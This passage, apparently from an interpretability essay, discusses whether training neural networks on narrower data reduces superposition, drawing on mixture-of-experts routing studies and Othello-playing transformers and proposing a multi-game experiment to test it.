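There are also reasons to doubt that sharing disappeared. The measure of features per dimension adds up the squared lengths of the features' directions, so two overlapping features, each with half the usual squared length, score the same as one full-length feature without overlap. In a different test with equally important features, Chaudhari and colleagues found that the experts stored all of them with overlap. In 461 of 1,000 experts trained from ordinary random starts, every stored feature overlapped with another.

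It isn't clear that experts in large language models receive narrow data. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert in one layer of each model, the researchers found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted which tokens the router would send there. They then sorted written descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. Each expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, whereas the latents of an expert that specialized in a single subject, such as medicine, should fall into one group.

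Random assignment would spread 20 latents across about 16.6 groups, so the experts seem to have some thematic focus. But that figure assumes groups of equal size. If the groups are unequal, random latents would fall into fewer of them, and the experts might be closer to random than they appear.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this mixture of subjects. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so an expert can handle several of them with little interference, just as the chess motif could share a dimension with a French verb. Training also pushes the router to divide each batch of text evenly among the experts, so if a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over several experts.

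These results describe which inputs reach an expert, not how the expert represents them. They suggest that we can't treat an expert in a language model as a network trained on one domain, even though it processes only a fraction of the data.

### The same architecture with different data

Othello provides a more direct comparison, since Li and colleagues trained the OthelloGPT design on both random games and championship games. The championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the random-game network. However, the two datasets differ in more than breadth. The championship data cover a narrower range of positions, because experts avoid many that random play reaches, but they are probably richer in useful features. Expert moves also depend on strategy, so many features that are useless for random games should help predict them.

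The two networks also do not perform equally well, as a fair comparison requires. Championship games are much scarcer than computer-generated ones, and the large difference in errors may reflect too little training data. Comparing the networks would therefore mix the effects of breadth, strategy and the amount of data.

*MetaOthello* varied the breadth of training data more carefully by training networks of the same design on either one game or an equal mixture of two. Adding a second game barely affected performance. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the network trained only on Othello scored 0.995. A network also trained on NoMidFlip, where a move flips at most the two outermost discs of a captured line, scored 0.991 on Othello.

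The directions for the two games differed most on the squares where their boards were most likely to differ. In the last layer, the probability that the boards disagreed on a square explained 95 percent of the variation in how much its directions differed. The directions for empty squares, which are the same in both games, were almost identical. Adding a similar game seems to require some extra features where the rules disagree and a signal for which game is in progress, rather than a second copy of everything, so removing that game would save little.

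Another mixture combined Othello with a version of the game whose moves were written in a scrambled code. The two versions have identical rules, but their directions for the same fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, about what chance would give. After the best single rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had therefore learned the same structure twice in different directions. The two copies could take up twice as many dimensions as one, or they could use the same dimensions in a different arrangement, since the two versions never appear in one game. Measuring how many dimensions the two sets of directions span together would distinguish these possibilities.

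The study has some limits as a test of narrow training data. The two-game networks trained on 40 million sequences and the one-game networks on 20 million, and every network used the same random seed. The researchers used linear probes to study directions, but they did not count all the features or test whether training on one game left fewer polysemantic neurons.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) varied the diversity of training data in another way, using networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Reconstructing the correct probabilities took more neurons when the data were more diverse. The paper describes this as a superposition of neurons, but its measure was the number of neurons that contributed to a prediction, not the number of features they represented. It also attributes the change to a different algorithm. A network trained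 on data with little diversity can retrieve memorized patterns, while one trained on diverse data has to infer the pattern from the sequence. That calculation may involve more neurons even if there are no more features to compress.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers could train separate networks with the same architecture and width on Othello alone and on mixtures of two, four and eight board games. Games are suitable because a program can list many of their features. The added games should have substantially different rules, since *MetaOthello* suggests that similar games share most of their representation. The comparison should be repeated at several widths, ranging from layers too narrow for the known Othello facts to layers wide enough for the facts of all eight games.

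Matching the networks' losses on Othello is harder. If Othello makes up one eighth of the broadest mixture, training every network on the same total number of games gives the broadest network only an eighth as many Othello games as a network trained on Othello alone. Matching the number of Othello games instead means training the broadest network on eight times as many games overall. Researchers could train the networks both ways and compare checkpoints with equal Othello loss.

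The measurements should use the same Othello positions and the same decoder and error limit for every network. They should cover each of the three claims separately:

1. **Polysemantic neurons:** how many unrelated Othello features each neuron responds to, including moves to different squares.
2. **Overlapping directions:** how much the directions for these features overlap, with interventions to confirm that the network uses them.
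3. **More features than dimensions:** how many features one decoder can read back from a layer, compared with the layer's width.

For the last measurement, researchers would also have to test positions from the other games, because a mixed network stores features of those games too. A parameter decomposition could look for mechanisms missing from the list, provided the number it finds stays stable when researchers allow it more pieces. Researchers could also score networks with random weights to see how high each score can be without learning, and train networks from several random starts to see how much the results vary.

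If narrow data relieve crowding, the Othello network should store fewer features in total, and their directions should overlap less. If rarer features take up the freed space instead, the total should stay about the same, and the network should represent Othello features that the mixed networks leave out. Chess would be a useful second domain because it has more rare patterns.

The widest layers could help show whether features share neurons because there are too few neurons or by chance. If all the features of eight games fit in a layer without overlap, a shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing. Features could still share neurons by chance, and the formula for chance collisions predicts that halving the number of features would cut the number of colliding pairs to about a quarter.

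*Sparse Transformer* (2026) suggests a smaller version of the experiment for language. The researchers took an MLP layer with 8,192 sparsely active neurons and trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce its output. The smaller layer's normalized error was 0.078. Because the wide layer's neurons are known, researchers can look for their functions in the narrow one.

To test the effect of breadth, researchers could train one small layer on activations from general text and another on activations from a single subject, then compare the two layers at equal error. They could first count how many of the 8,192 neurons activate on the single-subject text. This would test compression directly, although each small layer would learn to copy an existing network rather than learn the domain from scratch.
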